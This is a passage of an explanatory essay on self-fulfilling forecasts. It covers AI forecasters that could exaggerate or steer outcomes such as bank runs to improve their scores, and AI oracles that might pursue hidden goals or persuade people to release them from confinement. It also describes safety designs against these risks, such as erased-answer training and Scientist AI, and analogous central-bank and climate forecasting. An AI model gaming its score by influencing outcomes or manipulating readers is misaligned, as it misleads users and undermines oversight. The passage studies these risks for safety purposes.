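The theorems don't establish how large the errors usually are, so Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters who maximise the quadratic score. They first used yes-or-no questions where the probability of "yes" changed linearly with the forecast. When a one-point change in the forecast moved that probability by at most half a point, the largest errors reached the theoretical maximum.

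One of the worst cases looks like *f*(*p*) = 0.255 + 0.5*p*. The self-consistent forecast is 51%, but the best-scoring report is 100%, which makes the actual chance only 75.5%. Reporting 100% instead of 51% lowers the expected squared error only from 0.250 to 0.245, and a forecaster learning only from results would need tens of thousands of similar forecasts to notice the difference. Large errors are therefore a greater worry with an AI that can work out how its forecasts affect the outcome than with one that learns by trial and error.

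They also generated 1,000 random reaction functions for questions with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities. The median error was 0.076, the average was 0.100, and a quarter of the errors were larger than 0.138. An error of 0.1 is about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven.

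Errors above 5 to 10% were therefore common, but forecasts in these worlds often had a lot of influence, and the forecaster knew exactly how the worlds worked. The size of the error was only moderately correlated with the size of the influence (0.31). It was slightly more correlated with how far the self-consistent forecast was from giving every outcome an equal chance (0.41).

### Training that takes the outcome as given

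All these results assume a forecaster that chooses its report partly for the report's effects, but training may not produce one. In ordinary supervised learning, a developer compares each forecast with what happened and adjusts the model towards a forecast that would have scored better on that outcome. If a run follows a forecast of 70%, the adjustment raises the next forecast. The calculation leaves out the forecast's effect on the outcome, which programmers call a stop-gradient, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a lower forecast might have prevented the run.

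Over many similar banks, this method leads to a self-consistent forecast, as retraining did at the school. Which self-consistent forecast the AI reaches depends on where it starts. A forecast that starts at 70% tends to rise to 90%, and one that starts at 50% tends to fall to 10%. The method removes the AI's incentive to ruin the bank, but it doesn't give the AI any reason to save it.

Developers can also easily restore the incentive by accident. In reinforcement learning, they let a model try different answers and make the high-scoring ones more likely. If the answers affect the outcomes, the model can learn that announcing a run raises its score. Developers who use supervised learning but keep whichever version has the best total score also select for influence that raises the score. Hudson adds that a model trained only on past events might start steering outcomes once it infers that people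 are acting on its forecasts, and that economic competition could favour models that do this.

No-regret learning, a standard approach to repeated decisions, treats outcomes in a similar way. The AI's regret is the difference between its total score and that of an ideal adviser who knows the true chance of the outcome after each of the AI's announcements. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, average regret shrinks to zero if and only if the average forecasting error does. The result requires scoring the adviser on the outcomes that followed the AI's forecasts. If the adviser were instead scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would have produced, avoiding regret would again mean announcing whatever scores best. Even with regret defined correctly, the AI needs a long series of forecasts and could switch between 10% and 90% forever without regret.

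Boeken and colleagues instead propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and how often the event then happens. The bank AI's penalty would be zero for announcing 10%, 60% or 90%, and about 0.003 for announcing 100%. This removes the reward for predictability. However, the scorer has to estimate the true chance, which requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast, and preferably many more, but a bank usually fails only once. The three correct forecasts also tie, so the AI has no reason to avoid the one that ruins the bank.

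### Many forecasters, or two rivals

A prediction market weakens the incentive to exaggerate by dividing influence over the forecast among many traders. Suppose 100 traders each provide 1% of the money, and the market's forecast is the average of theirs. A trader who exaggerates bears the full loss for being wrong but moves the forecast only a hundredth as much as a sole forecaster would. In the bank example, her best report would be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true chance.

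This result assumes that the traders all know the reaction function, each make one forecast at the same time, and care only about their scores. A trader who provides half the money can still distort the market, and the small traders' forecasts will then be more accurate than the market's forecast. If every trader is small, the market can settle near 10% or near 90%, and no single trader can move it from one to the other.

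Hudson considers a decision maker who asks for a forecast under each option. A single forecaster can steer the choice by misreporting one option so that it gets rejected, because nobody will then find out whether that forecast was right. Suppose a regulator can lend money to a bank or arrange a takeover, and wants to keep all the bank's branches open. The chance of that is 50% with a loan and 25% with a takeover. The takeover's result is easier to predict, so the forecaster, which is scored for accuracy, claims that the chance with a loan is only 20%.

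Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters and give each its own accuracy score minus its rival's. Suppose one says 20% for the loan and the other truthfully says 50%. If the regulator acts on the more favourable forecast for each option, she chooses the loan. The liar's expected squared error is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar can expect to score −0.09 and the honest forecaster 0.09. If both say 20%, both score zero, and either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth. Steering the regulator towards a more predictable option would raise both accuracy scores equally, so neither would gain by it.

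Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning a situation where neither forecaster can gain by changing its report, both are honest about the best option and the regulator can identify it. No rule that treats the outcomes alike can achieve this unless the two forecasters' scores always add up to the same total. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters often have different information, and Hudson leaves that case to future work. The options also have to be specific enough. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence which dish he orders. The decision maker can handle a long list by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options. But the forecasters have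 only a weak incentive to be honest about options she will certainly reject.

In Hudson's experiments, small neural networks forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and a simulated decision maker used the forecasts to choose an action. When networks were trained in the usual way, except that the training calculation included their effect on the choice, they became good at predicting the chosen action's outcome and much worse at predicting the others. The decision maker's results soon stopped improving, whereas with competitive scoring both accuracy and results kept rising. Competitive training also removed steering that a network had already learned, in one version faster than removing the incentive alone.

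The method works less well for the newspaper, because no single person decides whether there will be a run. Even if the forecasters predict what would happen with and without a loan, depositors may react directly to the forecasts. Each option could then have several self-consistent forecasts. Two forecasters who give the same probability both score zero, whether it is 10% or 90%.

### Language models that forecast

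Developers now use scores of this kind to train language models. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. The model's calibration improved by 30 to 40%. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) reported accuracy gains of 7 to 10% for two smaller models that learned from actual outcomes.

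Afifi and colleagues trained their model on questions that already had answers, and it could search only for information from before each question's cutoff. Its forecasts couldn't change the outcomes, so it couldn't raise its reward by steering them. That makes this use of reinforcement learning safer than the theory might suggest, but the training doesn't show how the model would behave if people acted on its forecasts.

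No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models trained to forecast learn to influence outcomes to improve their scores. The closest evidence comes from Hudson's small networks, but Hudson built the influence into their training. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for training forecasters on a much larger scale and list self-fulfilling predictions among the main challenges.

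Overconfident reports wouldn't be enough to show that a model was steering. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that many questions in a test may depend on one event, such as the 2024 US presidential election. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. A model that says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. A model that treats one side's victory as certain gets either 0 or 1, which is worse on average. But if several models gamble like this, one of them will probably top the ranking. It is unclear whether current models do so, because their forecasts are often inconsistent across questions.

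A direct test would have to let forecasts change outcomes during training. Researchers could train one language model on simulated banks whose depositors read its forecasts, and another on simulated banks whose depositors don't. If only the first model learned to forecast more runs than occurred, it would be exaggerating because its forecasts affect what depositors do.

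## A founder asks an AI about her company: which of several self-fulfilling answers to give

Even an AI with no incentive to exaggerate may have to choose between several correct forecasts. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, so it affects how hard everyone works and how much money the company raises. If the AI gives no answer, the company has a 40% chance of success. For the cases where the AI does answer, Heitzig invented a reaction function, which gives these figures.

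| Announced chance of success | Actual chance |
|---|---|
| No answer | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |

If the AI told the founder 10%, 80% or 90%, that forecast would turn out to be accurate. The 80% forecast is unstable, as the 30% forecast was for the small party. An AI that kept revising its forecast would end up at 10% if it started just below 80%, and at 90% if it started just above.

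The founder asked the AI what will happen to her company, but by picking one of the three forecasts, the AI largely decides the outcome for her. It can't choose by accuracy, because each forecast would come true if given. Heitzig worries that a capable AI could use this freedom to pursue goals nobody gave it, such as making the world easier to predict. The aim is therefore to remove the AI's choice between forecasts without trying to remove its influence on the outcome.

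### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

One solution is to ask a question that has only one answer, such as how likely the company would be to succeed if nobody read the forecast. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to train an AI to answer it. Usually the founder reads the AI's forecast, and the AI gets no reward whatever happens. But occasionally, say on a random 1 in 100 questions, a device hides the forecast before anyone sees it. Once the company's outcome is known, an automated system scores the hidden forecast with a proper scoring rule.

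The AI is scored only when nobody has read its answer, so it does best by reporting 40%, the chance of success given that the device erases the forecast. It would gain nothing by frightening the investors, because they never see the forecasts that are scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke were mainly concerned with a more extreme danger, that a superintelligent AI might write an answer that persuades people to release it from confinement. The same design removes the reward for doing that.

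The method has several practical requirements. The AI must be unable to tamper with the scoring system. The question must have an answer that the scoring system can check, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors would still test the treatment after an erasure. The founder must not respond to an erasure by asking a second AI the same question, because the first AI could anticipate this and forecast what would happen after she read the second AI's answer.

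Heitzig objects that the founder does read the forecast, which makes the assumption behind it false. If the AI tells her 40%, her chance falls to 31%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment shows the same gap. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, the right prediction under their method is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent prediction is 10.5. With training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

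Still, someone may want a forecast that ignores its own effect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an AI about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. The founder may ask what will go wrong if she changes nothing, and she will be glad to prove the answer wrong. The AI would need to make clear that 40% was her chance before she asked, much as a pollster can label a poll result as such. The paper also proposes a version where the erasures happen only in the AI's internal model of the world, so no real user goes without an answer.

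Some questions also have the same best answer whether or not anyone reads it. If the founder asks which of her three products will sell best, the answer may increase sales of that product without changing which one comes first. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such questions "top answer preserving". Her question about the company's chances is not one of them. An investor who has already read the forecast needs to know what will happen now that it has been read.

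Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, suggest instead asking the AI how likely success would be if it answered 10%, if it answered 40%, and so on. Heitzig's objection doesn't apply to these questions, because the founder can be in one of the situations the AI considered. But the answers only fill in the table above, and someone still has to choose a row. Fornasiere and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI evaluates these hypotheticals accurately.

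### A predictor with no stake in the result

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this approach into a fuller design for the nonprofit LawZero. Their system, Scientist AI, has a predictor that estimates probabilities and a separate program, the scaffold, that decides what to release.

The predictor learns from a fixed collection of records. Each record is either a fact that someone measured or proved, or a claim that someone made. If the founder promises a million users in her pitch to investors, the collection includes only the fact that she promised this, and the predictor has to estimate whether it will happen. The predictor is trained to match the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with broad, neutral assumptions and updating on all the records.

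The predictor treats its own forecasts as interventions, as if they were imposed from outside. If it announces 90%, it can expect investors to react to the number, but it can't conclude that the product was better all along. If it treated the announcement as evidence instead, it would reason that an AI that announces 90% has presumably seen signs that the company is strong. Success would then look more likely even if no investor heard the forecast, and the forecast would seem to justify itself.

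Each possible announcement then has one correct estimate, the actual chance in the founder's table. The scaffold chooses what to announce, so the predictor doesn't need to find a self-consistent forecast.

Training is "consequence-invariant" if it never rewards or selects a predictor for what its forecasts cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates what this rule is meant to prevent with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Developers following the rule can't reward the predictor when its published forecasts come true, or release several versions and keep the one that scores best. They may add the outcomes to a later version's training data, but the earlier version gets no credit for them.

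Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If relabelling future events leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version the same way.

In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals whatever the predictor announces, provided that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is self-consistent, so a predictor with a hidden goal could use its forecasts to push the number towards 10 and hold it there. If the predictor treats up and down symmetrically, however, and it pushes upwards when the number is 5, it must push downwards equally hard when the number is −5. It therefore can't steer towards 10 from everywhere. It could still steer towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge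 this limit.

A start-up's success and failure are rarely mirror images in this sense, so the symmetry probably wouldn't rule out a bias towards one of them. The founder would have to rely more on the simpler rule against rewarding consequences.

### Written rules for breaking a tie

The scaffold looks for a self-consistent forecast to announce. If there isn't one, it can announce the forecast that would differ least from the result. If there are several, it must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues suggest calibration on past data, closeness to self-consistency, and a lower predicted probability of harm.

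The first two criteria don't help the founder's AI choose, because all three forecasts are exactly self-consistent and the predictor's fit to old records doesn't favour any of them. The remaining criterion is harm, and someone has to decide what counts as harm.

If the designers count the company's failure as a harm, the scaffold would select the forecast of a 90% chance of success. It also compares releasing a forecast with staying silent, and withholds any forecast that would raise the odds of harm too much. Announcing 10% would raise the odds of failure from 60:40 under silence to 90:10, a sixfold increase, so the scaffold would probably withhold it. But if the designers were more worried about investors losing their savings, 10% might look safest because it would discourage people from investing. Writing the rule down lets the founder and her investors see it and object to it, though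 it doesn't make the rule neutral.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the least committal forecast, regardless of its consequences. If that means the one closest to 50%, the AI would announce the precarious forecast of 80%.

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem is about a different risk, that training might produce a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if its forecasts, even after the scaffold has withheld some of them, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount. They prove that

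probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their distance from the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share by. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short because it only adds up the risk across the groups. The safety argument depends mostly on *C* and *R* being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove. They think *C* is small because nothing in training points towards the harm, and *R* is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. For example, a chatbot might seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes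 were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. If the mistakes were related, that share could be far larger, and nobody can calculate *R* directly.

This reasoning doesn't carry over well to the founder. A single announcement of a 10% forecast could ruin her company, and the forecast would still be correct because it is self-fulfilling. Even if the AI predicted perfectly, whoever wrote the scaffold's rules would determine which self-fulfilling forecast it gave her, and therefore what happened to her company.

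The design also assumes that nobody selected the training records to steer the outcome and that withholding a forecast is a safe default. If the AI withholds its forecast, the founder has a 60% chance of failure, which may not be acceptable. Much of the system is still a list of requirements. For instance, Bengio and colleagues specify how the records should distinguish facts from claims but don't provide a complete algorithm for sorting them.

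### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes that the AI report a credal set, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The AI then has to decide which set to report. Requiring the set to contain the actual chance after the AI announces it doesn't settle the choice, because the full range from 0% to 100% always meets that requirement, and 10% alone and 90% alone also meet it.

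Heitzig therefore considers how readers might use the set. A founder who hears "10% or 90%" may act on only the 90%, or ignore the report entirely. A credal set is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the chances that could result from readers acting on any part of it or on none of it.

The AI can build such a set by starting with nothing and adding only the numbers it has to.

1. The founder might ignore the report, which would leave her with a 40% chance. So the set must contain 40%.
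2. She might then act on 40%, which would give her a 31% chance. So the set must also contain 31%.
3. She could now act on 31% alone, which leads to 23%, or on 31% and 40% together, which leads to 27%. Both of those go in too.

The AI continues until acting on any part of the set produces no new numbers. If the numbers approach a limit without reaching it, the AI adds the limit. Mathematicians call the result a least fixed point. It is fixed because considering every way of acting on the set gives back the same set. It is least because each number had to be included, so every other set with this property contains it.

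A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest set exists, even if people react abruptly. In the Covid-19 example, which has no self-consistent forecast, the set containing only 0% and 100% is strongly self-consistent, but it doesn't help anyone plan. When announcements have no effect, the smallest set contains only the ordinary forecast.

For the founder, Heitzig calculated a set that contains every value from 10% to about 26% and scattered values up to 40%, but not 80% or 90%. If the AI gives no answer, the company's chance of success is 40%. This is below the tipping point at 80%, so the process never reaches the optimistic forecasts.

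Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version, which starts with 40% and all three self-consistent forecasts. This gives the whole range from 10% to 90%.

The scattered values would be awkward to report, so a simpler version allows only intervals. Under two conditions, the smallest interval has the no-answer chance at one end. At the other is the self-consistent forecast that the AI would reach by starting from the no-answer chance and repeatedly revising. The conditions are:

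- A higher single forecast never leads to a lower chance of success, and the reaction function has no jumps.
- Announcing a range never leads to a chance outside those that the individual numbers in the range would produce.

In the founder's case, the revisions go from 40% to 31%, 23%, 17%, 14% and eventually 10%, so the interval is 10% to 40%. Heitzig's founder breaks the second condition, because ambiguity unsettles her and pulls her chance back towards 40%, but the smallest interval is still the same.

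If the AI's reported range stops at the nearest stable self-consistent forecast, the founder's actual chance can fall outside it. If the chance with no answer were 60%, the nearest such forecast would be 90%, and the AI would report 60% to 90%. A founder who acted on the 60% would then have a 54% chance.

Heitzig proposes this as an addition to Scientist AI. The predictor would estimate the effect of each possible report, and the scaffold would use those estimates to work out the set. Developers could still train the predictor with an ordinary scoring rule, because it would estimate only single probabilities.

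### What a set costs

The table compares what the founder would hear under different rules and what would happen to her company. The last two rows use Heitzig's assumption that she reacts to the midpoint of a range but drifts further back towards 40% the wider the range is.

| Rule | Reported chance | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast as if nobody reads it | 40% | 31% |
| Self-consistent, with failure counted as harm | 90% | 90% |
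| Self-consistent, closest to 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Smallest interval | 10% to 40% | 22% |
| Range including every self-consistent forecast | 10% to 90% | 41% |

The smallest interval is a correct report, but it almost halves her chance compared with silence. The wider range leaves her about where she would have been without an answer. So whoever chooses between Heitzig's two versions still affects what happens to the company. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, and argues that either would do because the AI has nothing to select. That is an advantage if the main worry is an AI with hidden goals, but it is less reassuring to a founder who worries mainly about her company.

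Wide ranges are also easy to misread, because people usually take "10% to 90%" to mean that the forecaster knows very little. Here, the AI could know exactly how everyone would react to every forecast and still report that range, because the outcome depends on which forecast they act on. The AI would need to explain this, and the explanation might change how people react.

The smallest interval depends heavily on the no-answer chance. If that chance were 79%, the AI would report 10% to 79%, but if it were 81%, the AI would report 81% to 90%. Estimating any start-up's no-answer chance to within two percentage points would be difficult, and few founders can say what they would have done if they had never asked. Refusing to give a forecast might not be neutral either, because if the AI usually answers, investors may suspect that the forecast was bad.

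The AI also has to know how people would react to reports that it never makes. Even using only whole percentages, it could report any of 5,151 intervals or about 2.5 × 10^30 sets, but each company receives only one report. If Heitzig's two conditions hold, the AI needs to know only how people react to single numbers, but it would first have to establish that the conditions hold. Heitzig lists estimating these reactions as an open question. Randomly varying the reports would provide evidence, as it would for the school's exam forecasts, but it would mean telling some founders that their companies were likely to fail in order to measure the effect.

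Another difficulty is that a forecast about a company has more than one reader. Strong self-consistency covers any part of the set that readers might act on, as long as they all act on the same part. If the forecast is "10% to 90%", the founder may plan for 90% and hire staff, while her investors plan for 10% and keep their money. Heitzig's calculation doesn't guarantee that the resulting chance would be within the range.

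## Central banks, climate modellers and AI developers: institutions that forecast their own choices

Some institutions have to forecast their own decisions in public. A central bank publishes an inflation forecast several times a year. It also sets the interest rate, and higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which lowers inflation after a year or two. To forecast inflation two years ahead, the bank therefore has to assume something about what it will decide at every meeting until then.

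### Three assumptions about the interest rate

Suppose inflation in two years will be 4% minus half the average interest rate until then. The central bank targets 2% inflation, so it plans to raise rates enough to average 4% over the two years. The rate is now 2%, and financial markets expect an average of 3%.

| Assumption about the interest rate | Average rate | Inflation forecast |
|---|---|---|
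| It stays where it is | 2% | 3% |
| It follows market expectations | 3% | 2.5% |
| It follows the bank's own plan | 4% | 2% |

The Bank of England used to assume a constant interest rate in its main forecast. This assumption is simple and doesn't reveal anyone's plans, but the 3% in the table is a forecast of an outcome the bank intends to prevent.

The Bank later switched to the path implied by market prices. This approach is attractive because the nine members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee don't have to take a public position on future rates, according to *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), a review the Bank commissioned from a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. But members who don't believe the market's path won't believe a forecast based on it.

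When the forecast showed inflation still above 2% after two or three years, traders learned to infer that rates would have to rise further than they had expected. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, calls this a "convoluted fixed-point problem" in the speech *Central reservations*. In the example, readers have to work out that 4% is the only average rate the bank would still want to set if everyone expected it. Once they do, the market's path moves to 4% and the published forecast is out of date.

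Bernanke calls forecasts like these conditional, meaning that they depend on stated assumptions, which the forecaster may or may not believe. They are closer to interventional forecasts, because the bank's economists set the interest rate in the model by hand instead of treating it as evidence about the economy.

The Bank similarly assumes that the government will do only what it has already announced. In February 2021 it projected high unemployment because the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic, was officially due to end, though most people expected the government to extend it. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession, assuming that ministers would give households no help with their energy bills. Bernanke worries that people who miss such assumptions may become too gloomy and change what they do.

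The central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden instead publish the interest rates they expect to set, and use them in their economic forecasts. In the example, such a bank would publish 4% for the interest rate and 2% for inflation. Readers would learn little from the 2% alone, since a bank that can choose its rate will usually forecast that it will eventually meet its target. The interest rates are more informative. Even Levi, who thinks people can't usefully predict a choice while making it, could accept most of the rate forecasts, because they concern decisions at later meetings.

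Each participant in the Federal Reserve's rate-setting meetings anonymously submits the interest rates they think would be appropriate over the next few years, and the Fed plots these as dots on a chart. A participant who expects to lose the vote should still submit the rate they favour. The dots therefore show what each participant thinks the committee should do, which may differ from what they expect it to do.

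### Delphic forecasts and Odyssean promises

When a central bank says it expects to keep rates low, the statement could be a forecast or a promise. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) call statements that only forecast "Delphic", after the oracle at Delphi. They call statements that publicly commit the bank to a future action "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

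The difference between a forecast and a promise matters most when interest rates are near zero and the central bank can't cut them much further. Suppose the bank says in a slump that rates will stay at zero for three years. If this is a forecast, people learn that the bank expects the economy to be weak for three years, and they may spend less. If it is a promise to keep rates at zero even if the economy recovers after two years, people can expect a year of unusually cheap borrowing, and they may spend more.

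The promise is hard to believe, though. If the economy does recover after two years, the bank will want to raise rates, and nothing forces it to keep its promise. It needs to make the promise only because it would otherwise raise rates at that point.

Readers often treat guidance as news about the economy. According to an article from the Chicago Fed, when markets raise their estimates of future interest rates after a Federal Reserve meeting, private forecasters tend to raise their growth forecasts and lower their unemployment forecasts. Higher rates should slow growth, so the forecasters probably think the Fed has seen signs of a strong economy. The insulation programmes with budget top-ups had the same pattern, since a top-up was also evidence that installers were plentiful.

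Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, find that Odyssean guidance appears to have increased economic activity and moved inflation closer to the target from late 2011, after the Fed began to mention dates. But they also find that in the years just after the crisis, following a policy rule would have worked better than the Fed's guidance did. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the rule, so both findings depend on how well their model describes the economy.

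### How accurate the published rates were

*Central Bank Forecasts of Policy Interest Rates*, by Beechey and Österholm, compares the first few years of published rate forecasts in Norway and Sweden with market expectations. The central banks' forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, even though the banks set the rates themselves. At longer horizons, both failed tests of whether they were unbiased and made good use of the available information.

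The bank decides the rate, but its decision will depend on news about oil prices, wages and foreign economies, and it can't foresee that news much better than traders can.

Markets have sometimes predicted a central bank's interest rates better than the bank itself. Svensson (2015), in *Forward Guidance*, examines how well markets anticipated each published rate path and how closely their expectations matched it afterwards. Sweden's central bank once forecast high and rising rates while the market expected low and falling ones, and the market was right. Svensson blames the bank's policy of "leaning against the wind", which meant keeping rates higher than inflation alone would justify because of worries about household debt. (He had opposed this policy as one of the bank's deputy governors.) The disagreements in New Zealand were smaller, but the bank there also sometimes ended up following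 the market.

Staff at the three banks told Bernanke that markets treat their published rates as forecasts, not promises. The banks themselves may treat them as something in between. *Announcements of Interest Rate Forecasts* tests whether policymakers in New Zealand and Norway stick to the forecasts they have published.

One study finds that a central bank's past rate forecasts help explain its current decisions, even after accounting for the usual economic influences. This may be because policymakers dislike being visibly wrong, or because the old forecasts contain information about the economy that the statistical model leaves out.

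If the first explanation is right, a bank that wants a good forecasting record can get one by doing what it said it would do, even when the economy has changed. The AI in Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example had the same incentive, but a central bank can act on it much more directly, because it can make its forecast come true just by voting.

### London and Washington in 2026

Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England give its main forecast less prominence, publish alternative scenarios beside it, and warn readers clearly whenever the committee doesn't believe the assumptions. He left for later whether the committee should publish its own expected rates. They would be powerful guidance, and the committee might sometimes prefer to give none.

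In April 2026, when conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices very uncertain, the Bank of England went further than Bernanke had suggested. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month contains three scenarios, and Taylor points out that none of them is a central forecast. The Bank had last left out a central forecast in May 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

Taylor thinks a central forecast is unavoidable, because nobody can write a high or low scenario without a baseline to compare it with. In his speech he supplied the missing forecast, which he called Scenario T, for "traditional". It fell between the two milder scenarios. The Bank's staff had based the third, most severe scenario on energy prices so high that options markets implied only about a 5% chance of them being exceeded. A reader who gave the three scenarios equal weight would therefore have been far too worried.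 Taylor also cites the economist Charles Goodhart's warning that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to assume the middle one is the most likely.

He would like the Bank to consider publishing a model-based interest rate path, as Sweden does. Over the past 20 years, he says, the market's path has been a very poor predictor of rates in both Britain and the United States. One reason is that investors want compensation for risk, which can push the path above the rates they expect.

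In the earlier example, suppose everyone expects rates to average 4%, but compensation for risk raises the market's path to 4.5%. The model then forecasts inflation of 1.75%. If the committee thinks inflation will be 2%, it has to assume some extra spending to make up the difference. Taylor argues that the Bank's recent forecasts contained such assumptions. The extra spending did not happen, and from February 2025 to February 2026 the forecasts were repeatedly wrong in the same direction.

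By November, the committee had raised its rate to 4%. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month forecasts that inflation will peak at around 5% in mid-2027, but describes policy as "not on a pre-set path".

The Federal Reserve has also become more reluctant to forecast its own decisions. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, didn't submit a rate projection in June (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*). In November he was still rejecting routine signals about coming decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026). Meanwhile Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, publicly backed a possible quarter-point increase in December. Markets will still form expectations from what other officials say when the chair declines to forecast.

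A central bank can also publish what it would do in each scenario. Norway's and Sweden's central banks do this in the few scenarios they publish, while the European Central Bank sometimes leaves its response out. A reader who learns that a bank would raise rates by one percentage point if energy prices doubled understands its plans better, even if neither the reader nor the bank knows what energy prices will do.

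### Emissions scenarios without probabilities

Climate modellers are like a minister's advisor. They don't decide how much carbon dioxide the world emits, but the governments that read their work can change the emissions it describes.

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Researchers produced them with six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about what would drive emissions. They argued that nobody could say how likely any of the scenarios was, and that the full range was the best description of the uncertainty.

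The climatologist Stephen Schneider disagreed. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), he argued that people need to know how likely warming is before they can deal with it. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (*Nature*, 2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic had led the work on the 40 scenarios.

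Schneider's side has a practical point, because a city can't choose a sensible height for a sea wall without some view of how likely each scenario is. If experts don't provide probabilities, other people will. In the same month as Grubler and Nakicenovic's reply, climate scientists who wanted a probability range for future warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely because they had nothing better.

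Weighting scenarios equally favours whichever kind modellers happened to write more of. If 10 of 40 scenarios have high emissions, equal weights give high emissions a 25% chance. If modellers add 10 more versions of the same high-emissions story, the chance rises to 40% without any change in the world.

Grubler and Nakicenovic argued that probabilities don't suit human choices. Nobody can rerun the century to count how often emissions rise. Governments may also react to a published probability. If they read that high emissions are 80% likely, they might cut emissions in alarm, or decide that cuts are hopeless and build sea walls.

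These are good reasons to doubt any particular number, but they apply to some readers more than others. The city produces a tiny share of global emissions, so it can forecast them much as it forecasts the weather. The governments of the largest emitters can't, because they would partly be forecasting their own policies.

Later work mostly separated what people choose from how the climate responds. Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005), in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, attached probabilities to dangerous warming under different emissions pathways. The IPCC's 2021 assessment similarly gave a very likely range of warming for the last two decades of this century of 1.0 to 1.8°C in its lowest-emissions scenario and 3.3 to 5.7°C in its highest, without estimating how likely either scenario was.

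Scenario ranges let a government compare policies, but it still has to decide how much weight to give each range, and it may mistake one of the scenarios for a prediction. Herman Kahn, who developed scenario planning at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, often included a "surprise-free" scenario that continued current trends. Critics later objected that people would believe it, plan for it and so help to bring it about.

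### Moore's law and the arrival of powerful AI

AI developers both forecast their technology and decide what to build. Governments forecast it too, and can fund it, restrict it or require tests. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, examine forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and human researchers directed and checked it.)

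These forecasts have changed quickly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, although the two questions sound similar. When the review appeared in early 2026, some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI within one to four years.

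Sarma and colleagues argue that such forecasts help shape what they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, but they also make regulation seem urgent. Pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Sarma and colleagues don't measure either effect. The effects could partly cancel out, since a forecast that attracts investors may also attract regulators.

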